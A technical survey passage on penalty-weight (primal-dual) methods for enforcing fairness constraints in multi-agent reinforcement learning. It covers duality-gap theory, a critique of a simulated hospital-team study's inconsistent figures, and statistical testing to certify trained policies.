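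Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the ordinary and damped updates with a well-chosen fixed weight on simulated robots. On four navigation tasks with two cost limits each, the final average cost was over the limit in three of eight cases with the ordinary update, four with the damped update and four with the fixed weight. The ordinary update exceeded a limit of 25 by less than 2, while the damped update once reached 27.5 on a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues set the damped update's derivative term to zero, so this is a weak test of the full method.

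Designers often cap the weight so that it can't grow forever when the agents are unable to meet the requirement. In the example, a cap below 12 would leave the agents playing A in every round. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) proves that if the weight settles strictly inside its allowed range, the policy meets the requirements, because any remaining violation would still be pushing the weight up. The proof assumes that the policy changes continuously with the weight, but in the example the policy jumps at 12 and the weight never settles.

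A designer can use a known fair policy to set a safe cap on the penalty weight. Suppose the policy earns R₀ and exceeds the threshold by s, and let R* be the best average reward that meets the requirement. If there is no duality gap, no policy scores more than R* at the best weight λ*. The known policy scores R₀ + λ*s, so λ* is at most (R* − R₀)/s. For B, this limit is (9.8 − 8)/0.15 = 12. A designer who knows only that the total can't exceed 14 gets a limit of 40, which is still high enough for the weight to reach λ*.

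*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap by its effect on reward instead. The paper tests fixed weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on, and takes the largest one up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of its unpenalized return. In its experiments, the average weight peaked at less than half the cap. But a cap chosen to protect reward can be too low to enforce a requirement that greatly reduces reward. In the example, B earns only 57% of what A earns, so the rule would choose a cap of 10 and the agents would never leave A.

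### Zero duality gap for one agent

Under the conditions of a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), the best weighted score of a single agent equals the best reward it can earn within the rules. The agent maximises one expected discounted reward while others must reach set levels. All rewards must have bounds, and some policy must exceed every requirement by a margin. The proof has three steps:

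1. Describe each policy by its discounted frequencies of states and actions, as in the previous section. Every expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies.
2. For a single agent, the average of two policies' frequencies is always achievable by some third policy. At a requirement halfway between two others, the agent can therefore earn at least the average of the best rewards at those two.
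3. The trade-off curve between reward and requirement therefore never bends inwards, and a straight line with the right slope touches it at the required level.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks. If a network can approximate any policy to within ε in every state, the frequencies change by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the loss is small when the network is flexible enough.

The theorem concerns the value of the best policy and doesn't show how to find that policy. Even at the right weight, a forbidden policy can tie for the highest score, as A does at λ = 12. Computing the best policy for each weight is also intractable in general.

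The theorem also applies only if the required quantity adds up over steps, which Jain's index doesn't. A program can get around this by giving the index as a reward at the end of each episode and letting the agent observe everyone's running totals. The theorem also covers a team only if the team can act like a single agent, because independent agents can have a positive gap.

### A task that no fixed weight can specify

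Paternain and colleagues also wrote that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Two years later, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), the same four researchers showed that these algorithms don't generally converge to an optimal policy. In their counterexample, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and has a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

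The task is easy to solve by hand. If the agent chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place. But suppose it earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. At most one region can then get its third.
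- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives no guidance.

The duality gap is zero here and the correct weights are 1 and 1, but knowing them doesn't determine which policy to use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, but solving a constrained problem often requires a policy that makes random choices. When it does, several policies must tie for optimal at the correct weights.

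### Why stopping can leave an unfair policy

The adaptive weight still solves the monitoring task, as long as it keeps changing. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that the agent always plays a best policy for the current weight, that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, and that the measured rewards are unbiased. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one. Its expected average reward is within ηb²/2 of the best possible, where b is the largest deviation from a requirement in one step. In the example with A and B, b is 0.35, so the shortfall in reward is at most about 0.06 when η = 1.

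This guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions taken while the weight changes, so it doesn't extend to a single policy taken from that sequence and frozen. In the A/B/C example, stopping at a random moment after the initial climb yields A with probability 30%. In that case, the deployed agents would have an index of 0.5 in every run, even though the average index in the training log would be near 0.85.

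Waiting longer doesn't help, because there is nothing for the method to converge to. An optimal policy and its weight have to satisfy three conditions:

- The policy has the highest score at that weight.
- It meets the requirement.
- The weight is zero unless the policy meets the requirement exactly.

At a weight of zero, only A has the highest score, but it breaks the requirement. Any positive weight requires an index of exactly 0.85, which none of A (0.5), B (1) and C (0.9) has. Only the lottery that picks A 30% of the time satisfies all three conditions, at λ = 12.

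A team could store every policy from training and draw one at random for each run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for large networks, and averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. A simpler option is to test stored policies and deploy one that passes. In the example, this selects B, which is fair in every run but has a reward 1 lower than C's.

### Letting the weight move after training

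Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the weight part of what the agent observes. During training, the program samples many weights, and the agent learns a good response to each. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the program keeps measuring violations and updating the weight. The agent switches behaviour as soon as the updated weight requires a different response.

In the monitoring task, this agent switched between always leaving the first region and always staying there. Neither policy solves the task on its own, but over 1,000 rounds of ten steps the agent spent a third of its time in that region. An ordinary primal-dual learner had to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In one case its policy took about 8,000 rounds to change after the penalty weight passed 1, so its violations lasted longer. In a larger task, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its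 time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps.

A weight shared by a team also replaces shared randomness, because two agents that see the same weight can switch from A to B in the same round without observing each other. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) uses the oscillating weights in this way to make agents alternate between tasks. The agents pass the weights to each other over a network and don't need to know each other's states.

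*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies a similar method to as many as 1,000 agents that share an electricity grid. Each agent averages its weight with its neighbours' weights. The cost was within 0.2% of a central controller's. When the agents didn't exchange weights, they stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely.

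The method assumes that no agent affects another's state, and that both the reward and the limited quantity are sums with one term per agent. Under these assumptions, coordinating the agents' random choices brings no benefit, so the multi-agent duality gap disappears. A limit on an agent's share of the work can be written as such a sum, although Jain's index isn't one. For example, "agent 1 does at most 40% of the work" means that agent 1's work minus 40% of the total work is at most zero.

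### Targeting unfair runs

An adaptive weight constrains whatever quantity the program measures in step 3. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) point out that this quantity is usually an average, which gives little information about extreme cases, and they propose two alternatives.

To limit the probability of a violation to δ, the program records 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then subtracts δ. Suppose at most 10% of runs may have an index below 0.85. The weight rises by 0.9η after an unfair run and falls by 0.1η after a fair one. A now scores 14 − 0.9λ, B scores 8 + 0.1λ and C scores 9 + 0.1λ. C, which the agents never played under the average requirement, now always beats B because both count as fair and C has the higher total. C also beats A when λ is above 5. The agents therefore play A in 10% of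 runs and C in the rest, for an average total of 9.5.

With δ = 0, the weight rises until it passes 5 and then stays there, because fair runs don't lower it. The agents play C from then on, which is the best outcome that is fair in every run. This works only if the agents can avoid unfair runs entirely. If chance sometimes makes a run unfair whatever they do, the weight grows forever or until it reaches its cap.

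To limit severity, the program records how far the violation exceeds a tolerance, or zero if it doesn't, and again subtracts δ. This bounds the conditional value at risk, the average violation in the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of runs. With a tolerance of zero and δ = 0.01, the bound for the worst 10% is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. A falls short by 0.35, so the agents can play it in about 3% of runs.

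Tabas and colleagues apply these limits to the state at each step and give earlier steps more weight. A 10% limit then allows either one run in ten to be unsafe throughout or every run to be unsafe for a tenth of the time. For a per-run fairness guarantee, the program should apply the test once, at the end of each run.

Tabas and colleagues tested both changes with two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the permitted region. The modified penalty enforced a 10% limit on the probability of violations better than the ordinary penalty did. In the severity test, the ordinary penalty made the agents too cautious and lowered their rewards, so a limit on the average can also be stricter than intended. They leave open how to handle agents that sacrifice more than others to meet a shared limit, and a fairness application may need to limit that sacrifice too.

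### When the environment is uncertain

A designer may want a requirement to hold even if the real environment differs from the simulator. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding this condition can reopen the duality gap for a single agent. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward in one place but must also spend some time in another. It can stay in the first place or try to move, and an attempt fails with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. It always returns from the second place.

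The reward is lowest when the failure rate is 25%, because the agent then leaves the first place more often. The requirement is hardest to meet when the rate is 75%, because the agent then rarely reaches the second place. The designer has to judge the same policy by both rates, although they can't both be true, and this bends the trade-off curve inwards.

Ma and colleagues calculate a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. At an achievable requirement of 0.1, their formulas give a best reward of 1.727 and a promised value of 1.755, so the gap is only about 0.03. The agent can close it with a lottery before each run, choosing with probability 45% to attempt every move and otherwise to attempt none.

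They also note that a positive gap doesn't prove that adaptive weights will fail. Their own algorithm has no weights and works much like Chen and colleagues' algorithm in the previous section, but it also keeps the best permitted policy found so far. The proof allows for small violations and an error in the reward that grows with the differences between the possible environments.

### Tasks that never end

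Some systems, such as a dispatch service, have no natural end, so designers can judge them by the average reward per step over an unlimited time. Discounting would be a poor substitute, because a limit on discounted cost doesn't necessarily limit the long-run average cost.

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that the duality gap is also zero in this setting if some policy meets the requirement. The result covers one agent and policies that depend only on the current state. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good. The usual proof fails because the achievable frequencies don't form a convex set.

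The monitoring task shows why. Suppose the agent starts in R₁, earns reward for time spent there, and must spend at least half its time in R₂. Every trip between the regions passes through the base, so the agent earns slightly less than 1/2 per step. It can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 by making fewer trips, but no policy that ignores the past reaches 1/2. Yu and colleagues show that only boundary points of this kind are missing, so the best value doesn't change. They leave open whether the gap is zero when an environment has regions that the agent can't travel between.

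Their learning algorithm uses an adaptive weight. Over T steps, its total violation and its total loss of reward grow roughly in proportion to T^(2/3). Part of the difficulty is that every change of weight changes the reward the agent is learning about, so its earlier estimates become less accurate. (Tabas and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating reward and cost separately and combining them with the current weight.)

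Later in 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee removed the changing weight in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their agent observes its accumulated violation, is penalized when this total rises above zero, and gets the penalty back when the total falls. The penalty per unit of violation grows with the total, up to a fixed maximum. The penalty rule never changes, so the agent doesn't have to relearn it. Violation and lost reward now grow roughly with √T, the best possible rate. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 while T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the constants also matter. The proof covers a single agent with finitely many states and assumes that some optimal policy ignores the past. Later surpluses can also cancel earlier violations, so an agent could be overworked for a long stretch if lighter work later makes up for it.

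## A hospital simulation that compared fixed penalties with an adaptive constraint

Ekpo and colleagues compared an adaptive weight on Jain's index with fixed weights, using the simulated hospital team from the first section. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, calls the method Fair-GNE, after the generalised Nash equilibrium, and the revision calls it AdaFair-MARL. In both versions, the adaptive weight produces a much fairer team at the strictest threshold. But some of the published figures contradict each other, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the weight.

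### The task and the team

The simulator, MARLHospital, comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ekpo, La and colleagues, 2025). Three agents move between stations, handle equipment and treat a patient. In the task used here, they have to put a board under the patient, compress the chest, attach a breathing pump and give rescue breaths, in that order. The sample configuration requires three compressions and two breaths. Picking up and placing the board and the pump takes four more actions, for a total of nine besides walking.

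The agents in the simulator's specialised team can all perform every action, but they differ in skill. One is best at compressions, another at rescue breaths, and the third at defibrillator shocks, which this task doesn't require. A more skilled agent works faster, so the team has a reason to leave some agents idle.

The team earns a reward for each completed step, whichever agent does it. The program counts the work completed by each of the three agents and calculates Jain's index from those counts. If the agents complete nine counted actions, a threshold of 0.85 permits only the divisions 3, 3, 3 and 4, 3, 2. A division of 4, 4, 1 fails because its index is 0.82.

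All agents learn with QMIX, an algorithm that estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines these into a team estimate. The adaptive method adds λ × (index − τ) to the reward and adjusts the weight λ with the Lagrangian update, up to a cap of 20, while the baselines keep the weight fixed. The paper's first version averages results over three training runs with different random seeds, and the revision uses five runs of 1.25 million steps.

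### The reported results

The first version reports these averages:

| Fair-GNE | Task success | Weight | Jain's index | Episodes meeting τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 ± 0.00 | not reported |
| Fixed weight | 0.95 | 10 | 0.33 ± 0.00 | not reported |
| Fixed weight | 0.96 | 50 | 0.33 ± 0.00 | not reported |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 19.0 ± 0.4 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 88% |
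| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 0.91 | 12.4 ± 8.0 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 95% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.65 | 0.92 | 6.0 ± 2.1 | 0.52 ± 0.32 | 99% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.55 | 0.92 | 5.4 ± 3.2 | 0.64 ± 0.30 | 100% |

An index of 0.33 means that one agent did all the counted work under every fixed weight. The revision reports somewhat fairer baselines:

| AdaFair-MARL | Task success | Weight | Jain's index | Episodes meeting τ |
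|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | not reported |
| Fixed weight | 0.87 | 10 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | not reported |
| Fixed weight | 0.90 | 30 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | not reported |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 99% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.4 ± 7.6 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 99% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 100% |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 100% |

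At τ = 0.85, the adaptive team is far fairer than any baseline and completes the task slightly more often than the team with no penalty. It succeeds less often than teams with large fixed penalties, by 10 percentage points in the first version and 4 in the revision.

The results at the other thresholds are weaker. In the first version, tightening the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 lowers the average index from 0.64 to 0.44, although a stricter requirement should make the team fairer. In the revision, stricter thresholds do produce higher average indices, but only the results at 0.85 and 0.65 differ significantly from the fixed-weight baselines. The revision uses a rank test with a significance level of 0.0125. If the test is two-sided and compares five runs with five, a difference is significant only when every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other.

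### Why the fixed penalties did so little

The failure of the fixed weights resembles the earlier example in which no weight selected the best fair outcome, but in that example equality greatly reduced the agents' reward. Here the team is rewarded for finishing the task, whoever does the work, so sharing the work at most delays the reward. A weight of 50 should easily outweigh that delay. The first version's fixed penalties use the Gini coefficient, which is 0.67 when one agent does everything. With a weight of 50, the penalty is then about 33, while the whole task earns about 9. An even split that also finishes the task would avoid most or all of this penalty.

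The problem therefore seems to lie in how the agents learned or how the program applied the penalty, not in the size of the weight. In the paper that introduced the simulator, Ekpo and colleagues subtract the penalty at every step, so agents can reduce the total penalty by sharing the work or by finishing sooner. If the later baselines use the same formula, this might explain why larger weights raised the success rate but barely changed the division of work.

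That earlier paper also tested fixed weights on specialised teams, with four seeds and one million steps. Its penalty combined unequal workload with a measure of how badly tasks matched the agents' skills. With 70% of the penalty on workload, the Gini coefficient was 0.32 at a weight of 0, 0.40 at 1 and 0.35 at 4, so larger weights did not clearly reduce inequality. These teams completed the task in only 7–11% of episodes. Agents that have hardly learned the task may divide their work fairly evenly by accident, which could be why the unpenalised team was less unequal here than in the later experiments.

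### Figures that contradict each other

At τ = 0.75, the revision reports that 99% of episodes met the threshold and that the average index was 0.67. If both figures described the same episodes, the average would be at least 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74, even if the other 1% scored zero. The index for three agents can't fall below 1/3, so with an average of 0.67, at most 81% of episodes could have reached 0.75.

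The first version has a larger conflict at the same threshold. It reports 95% compliance, but its average of 0.44 means compliance could be at most 26%. At τ = 0.65, it reports 99% compliance, but its average of 0.52 means compliance could be at most 59%.

Some of the standard deviations are also too large for the other reported figures. At its loosest threshold, the revision reports that every episode reaches 0.55 and the average is 0.60, so the standard deviation can't be much above 0.16, but the table gives 0.28. At τ = 0.85, 99% compliance and an average of 0.93 allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.10, but the table gives 0.15. Four runs at 1.00 and one at 0.66 would produce 0.93 ± 0.15, for example, but then at most 93% of episodes could comply. For the team with no penalty, the table gives an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10, but no value can fall below 1/3,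 so the values can hardly vary at all.

There are several innocent ways in which such conflicts could arise:

- **Different episodes.** The first version describes its compliance rate as measuring how often the agents meet the threshold during training. Agents try random actions during training, which tends to spread the work. The average index may come from later episodes with less exploration.
- **Different action counts.** If the program that checked compliance counted movement and idle steps, which the revision's average index leaves out, the agents would look more equal.
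- **Episodes without any work.** Jain's index is 0/0 when nobody has completed anything. A program might enter such episodes as zero in the average and leave them out of the compliance rate. This could also explain the impossible spread for the team with no penalty.
- **A copying or rounding mistake.** A few figures could come from different sets of runs. Rounding alone could explain only small differences, like the one at τ = 0.65 in the revision, where the average is about 0.01 too low.

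The published figures don't show which of these happened, but they limit how much the third explanation can account for. About 40% of episodes would have to contain no work to bring the first version's average down to 0.44 at τ = 0.75, but the team completed the task in 91% of episodes.

The compliance column is blank for every fixed weight, yet Ekpo and colleagues write that it confirms that fixed penalties give no guarantee at any weight. They could have tested all the teams at all four thresholds. The missing rates would also help show whether random exploration explains the high compliance rates in the first version. If it does, the team with no penalty should also have complied often during training.

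If the best fixed-weight team's average of 0.47 is correct, at most 26% of its episodes can have reached 0.85, so it clearly failed the strictest requirement. At τ = 0.55, the same average allows up to 63% of episodes to reach the threshold, so it is much less clear whether the team failed.

### A weight stuck at its cap

At τ = 0.85, the revision's adaptive weight ends at 20.0 ± 0.0, exactly its cap, so the cap rather than the update rule determined the final weight. A weight can indicate that the agents meet the requirement only if it settles below its cap.

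The weight could have reached its cap of 20 very early in training. If one agent does all the work, the index is 0.52 below the threshold, and with the revision's step size of 0.01, the weight would rise from 0 to 20 in about 3,900 updates. The revision describes an update after every environment step, so this would take less than 1% of training. If the weight then stayed at 20, the adaptive method was almost the same as a fixed penalty of 20.

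The weight stayed high even though nearly every episode met the threshold. This can happen because the update uses the index throughout the episode, while the table reports only its final value. Suppose one agent does the first three of the nine actions, a second does the next three, and a third does the last three. The final index is 1, but the index after each action averages only 0.63, because it is low while one agent has done everything. If the actions are evenly spaced, this episode raises the weight even though the final division is equal. The constraint is therefore stricter than requiring an equal division at the end, and a high weight doesn't necessarily mean that the final division is unfair.

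Neither version tests the obvious control, a fixed weight of 20 with the same penalty. The revision tests fixed weights of 10 and 30, which gave an index of 0.43 and 0.47, compared with 0.93 for the adaptive method. If those baselines used the same penalty formula as the adaptive method, the final weight can't explain the difference, but the gradual start might, since it lets agents learn the task before the penalty becomes large. If the formulas differed, as they did in the first version, either the fairness measure or the weighting method could be responsible.

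The timing of the penalty also matters. Including τ in the formula made no difference in the earlier examples, but if the program applies λ × (index − τ) at every time step, the total depends on how long the episode lasts. At λ = 20 and τ = 0.85, a perfectly equal team earns a bonus of 3 per time step, while completing a step of the task earns about 1. After sharing the first three actions equally, the agents could earn more by idling until time runs out than by treating the patient. They still succeeded in 86% of episodes, so perhaps they never learned to do this. Alternatively, the program may apply the term once per episode, as the revision's algorithm listing does, which would remove the incentive to idle.

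The runs in which the weight reached 19.0 must have used different settings from those in the first version's appendix. The appendix gives a step size of 0.0005 and an update every 5,000 environment steps for algorithms like QMIX. With episodes of at most 50 steps, as in the simulator paper, those settings could raise the weight only to about 3, even over 1.25 million steps of training.

### The convergence theorem

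The first version also claims a theoretical guarantee for finite policy spaces. The guarantee requires that the agents find the exact best policy for each weight and that some policy exceeds the fairness threshold. According to the theorem, the policy and the weight then converge to a saddle point, where the policy is best for the weight and the weight needs no further adjustment. According to a corollary, the final policy meets the threshold.

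The theorem fails if the agents can choose only between A = (14, 0) and B = (4, 4) from the earlier example. Its assumptions hold because B's fairness exceeds a threshold of 0.85, but no saddle point exists, and the agents keep switching between A and B, as in the previous section.

The appendix may instead refer to policies that assign a probability to each action, with finitely many states and actions. The theorem still fails for agents that act independently, because the game in which two agents specialise or share has a positive duality gap when the index must average 0.85, and a problem with such a gap has no saddle point.

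The revision relies on a narrower geometric result. Jain's index is the squared cosine of the angle between the vector of agents' workloads and the direction of equal shares. A threshold of 0.85 allows an angle of up to about 23 degrees, so the permitted workloads form a cone. The cone is convex, so the average of any two permitted workloads is also permitted. But the agents adjust neural network parameters, not workloads, so this doesn't establish the convexity that the revision's optimality theorem assumes.

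### Attaining fairness and certifying it

Despite these problems, the experiments are reasonable evidence that this kind of training can make a team much fairer. At the strictest threshold, the average index was 0.89 in one version and 0.93 in the other, while no fixed weight produced an average above 0.47. This comparison doesn't depend on the disputed compliance rates, but it assumes the averages are right. The evidence that adapting the weight caused the difference is weaker, because there is no result for a fixed weight of 20.

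The evidence also comes from one task with three agents. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* lists AdaFair-MARL among constraint-based methods that it describes as easy to interpret but often specific to one domain.

A later paper, *A Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Scheme for Trauma Resuscitation* (Ekpo, Taylor and Molu, 2026), uses a different algorithm and a synthetic 20-minute episode with seven healthcare workers, so it doesn't extend the test to larger teams of learning agents. It gives the correct range for Jain's index but requires only that the index reach 0.2. If two workers split all the work equally and the other five did nothing, the index would be 0.29 and the team would still meet the requirement. Each worker also minimises a cost function that includes the square of the index, so this part of the objective rewards inequality.

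A hospital would install one trained policy, so a certificate would have to be based on that policy's compliance rate, not an average over five policies. The tester would have to freeze the policy, decide in advance which actions count and when to measure the index, and then run new episodes. The tester could run the same test on a policy trained with a fixed weight of 30.

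## Certifying a trained policy by testing

A test like the one described for the hospital team can certify a joint policy however the agents learned it, even if they learned it with a fixed penalty. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves this for games with several agents, provided that the test episodes are new and independent.

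### Running the test

1. Fix the claim, for example that at least 95% of runs end with a Jain's index of 0.85 or more. This includes deciding which actions count as work and how to score a run in which nobody works.
2. Fix the test distribution, which determines how the program draws starting conditions, workloads and random events.
3. Fix the error rate δ, the highest acceptable chance that a policy passes although the claim is false.
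4. Freeze every agent, switch off exploration, and run the planned number of episodes, each from a fresh start.
5. Compute a confidence bound on the policy's true rate of unfair runs. Accept the policy if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reject it.

A rejected policy isn't necessarily unfair. Adalat and colleagues call a result inconclusive if the threshold lies inside the confidence interval, since the true rate could then be on either side.

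At 95% confidence, a policy that falls short of the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This doesn't mean that a policy that passes has a 95% chance of being fair. For example, if a team produces only unfair policies, every policy that passes is unfair.

### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a policy is unfair in 5% of runs. The chance that N independent runs are all fair is 0.95ᴺ, which first drops below 5% at N = 59. So if all 59 runs are fair, we can claim with 95% confidence that the policy is fair in at least 95% of runs. Claiming a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence requires 299 runs, all of them fair.

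After N runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/N). *REIN* (2026) applies this formula to language models that answer a question wrong on every attempt. After 8 wrong answers out of 8, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and after 64 out of 64, it could be as high as 4.6%.

The formula also shows that a few training runs establish little about a training method. If five runs out of five produce a fair policy, the method's success rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. The hospital study used five seeds, so even if all five had produced fair policies, it could not have established a higher lower bound than this.

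A test that allows no failures rejects many good policies. A policy that is unfair in only 1% of runs has a 45% chance of at least one unfair run in 59. The tester can allow for a few unfair runs by planning a longer test:

| Unfair runs allowed | Episodes needed | Chance that a policy with 1% unfair runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

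These numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is exactly δ. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) prefer this bound to the usual normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are very rare.

An average guarantee requires a bound on the mean of the index instead. For a measure between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean above the sample mean minus

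√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, this margin shrinks to 0.05 after about 600 episodes, so a policy then needs a sample mean of 0.90 to certify an average of 0.85. With three agents, the index ranges only from 1/3 to 1, which cuts the requirement to 267 episodes, as long as the tester also gives runs without any work a score in that range.

The margin grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. GS and colleagues report that a simulated robot earned a mean reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but its Hoeffding lower bound was −278. The margin of 300 implies that they allowed for a reward range of about 20,000, which makes the bound useless here.

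### Tests of trained policies

GS and colleagues designed their test for buyers who can run a supplier's policy but can't look inside it. They tried it on twelve policies, one for each combination of four training algorithms and three simulated robot tasks. A run failed if the robot didn't complete the task or if its safety cost exceeded 100. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. A fairness test should likewise require both task completion and fairness, because a team that does almost no work can still divide it equally.

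Only two policies passed, both from an algorithm with an adaptive penalty weight. On one task, one of these policies never exceeded the cost limit in 10,000 runs. A policy from another algorithm with an adaptive weight exceeded it in 80% of runs on the same task, although it had been trained to keep its average cost at or below 25. Knowing the training method was therefore little help in predicting whether a particular policy would pass.

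One policy narrowly failed, with a failure rate of 4.6% but an upper bound of 5.1%. GS and colleagues had made their bounds strict enough to hold for nine noise settings at once. For a single test planned in advance, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. The tester therefore has to decide which claim to test before seeing the results.

Adalat and colleagues set a separate requirement for each agent. This suits fairness well, because a tester can require every agent to complete at least three of twelve tasks in 90% of runs and see which agents fall short. To make all the certificates hold together, the tester divides δ by the number of agents (a Bonferroni correction). The tester can use the same episodes for every agent. With three agents and 1,000 episodes, the margin on either side of each estimate grows only from 4.3 to 4.9 percentage points.

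In one of their games, an agent had to collect an apple without getting zapped by another player in at least 80% of runs. The estimated success rate was 81.7%, with an interval from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the result was inconclusive. If the true rate is 81.7%, confirming that the agent meets the requirement would typically take about 6,400 episodes instead of 1,000. In another game, the interval ran from 46.0% to 54.6%, above the required 40%. These figures are averages over five policies trained with different seeds, so they don't certify any one policy. In the second game, for example, four policies at 55% and one at 32% would give the same average of about 50%, even though one policy misses the requirement.

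### Algorithms that may return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made a test of this kind part of the learning algorithm. They published the idea in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The algorithm a receives data D and has to satisfy

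Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate, then tests that candidate on the other part. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. According to the research group's website, UMass' *AI Safety*, the difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept it within the required 0.05 and always returned a solution.

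In another experiment, the algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. The standard algorithm's objective penalized dangerously low blood sugar, but the algorithm often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment after three to six months of data. It only required a new treatment to be no worse than the old one. A team could likewise require a new policy to produce no more unfair runs than the current rota, but this would accept an unfair policy if the rota is just as unfair.

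The search for a candidate can use any training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to be helpful while limiting the average harmfulness of their answers. It uses an adaptive weight with a safety margin, then tests the model on separate prompts. In 30 trials with a permitted error rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 9.5%, so 30 trials were just enough to support the claim that the rate is within the 10% limit. But every candidate passed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

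Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with an adaptive weight without a safety margin or final test. Their method produced a safe model at each of five increasingly strict limits, while the models trained with the adaptive weight exceeded the two strictest. They trained only one model per method at each limit, so this is weak evidence about how often either method fails.

Their test uses Student's t-distribution, which assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal. This assumption can fail badly for a fairness index. Suppose one agent does everything in 10% of runs and the three agents share equally in the rest, so the true mean of the index is 0.93. A sample of 20 runs has a 12% chance of including only runs with equal sharing. Such a sample has no variation, so the t-test gives a lower bound of exactly 1. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error but needs more runs.

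### Choosing among many candidates

Testing many policies, each with a small chance of wrongly passing, and keeping whichever passes makes the certificate much weaker than it looks. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that are each unfair in slightly more than 5% of runs, and runs the 59-episode test on each. Each policy has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Rerunning a failed test until the policy passes causes the same problem.

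The simplest solution is to choose a policy using one set of episodes and then test only that policy on a new set. The final test still needs 59 episodes. Alternatively, the team can divide the error rate by 20, in which case a policy passes only if all 117 of its test episodes are fair. This takes up to 2,340 episodes, but it can certify several policies at once.

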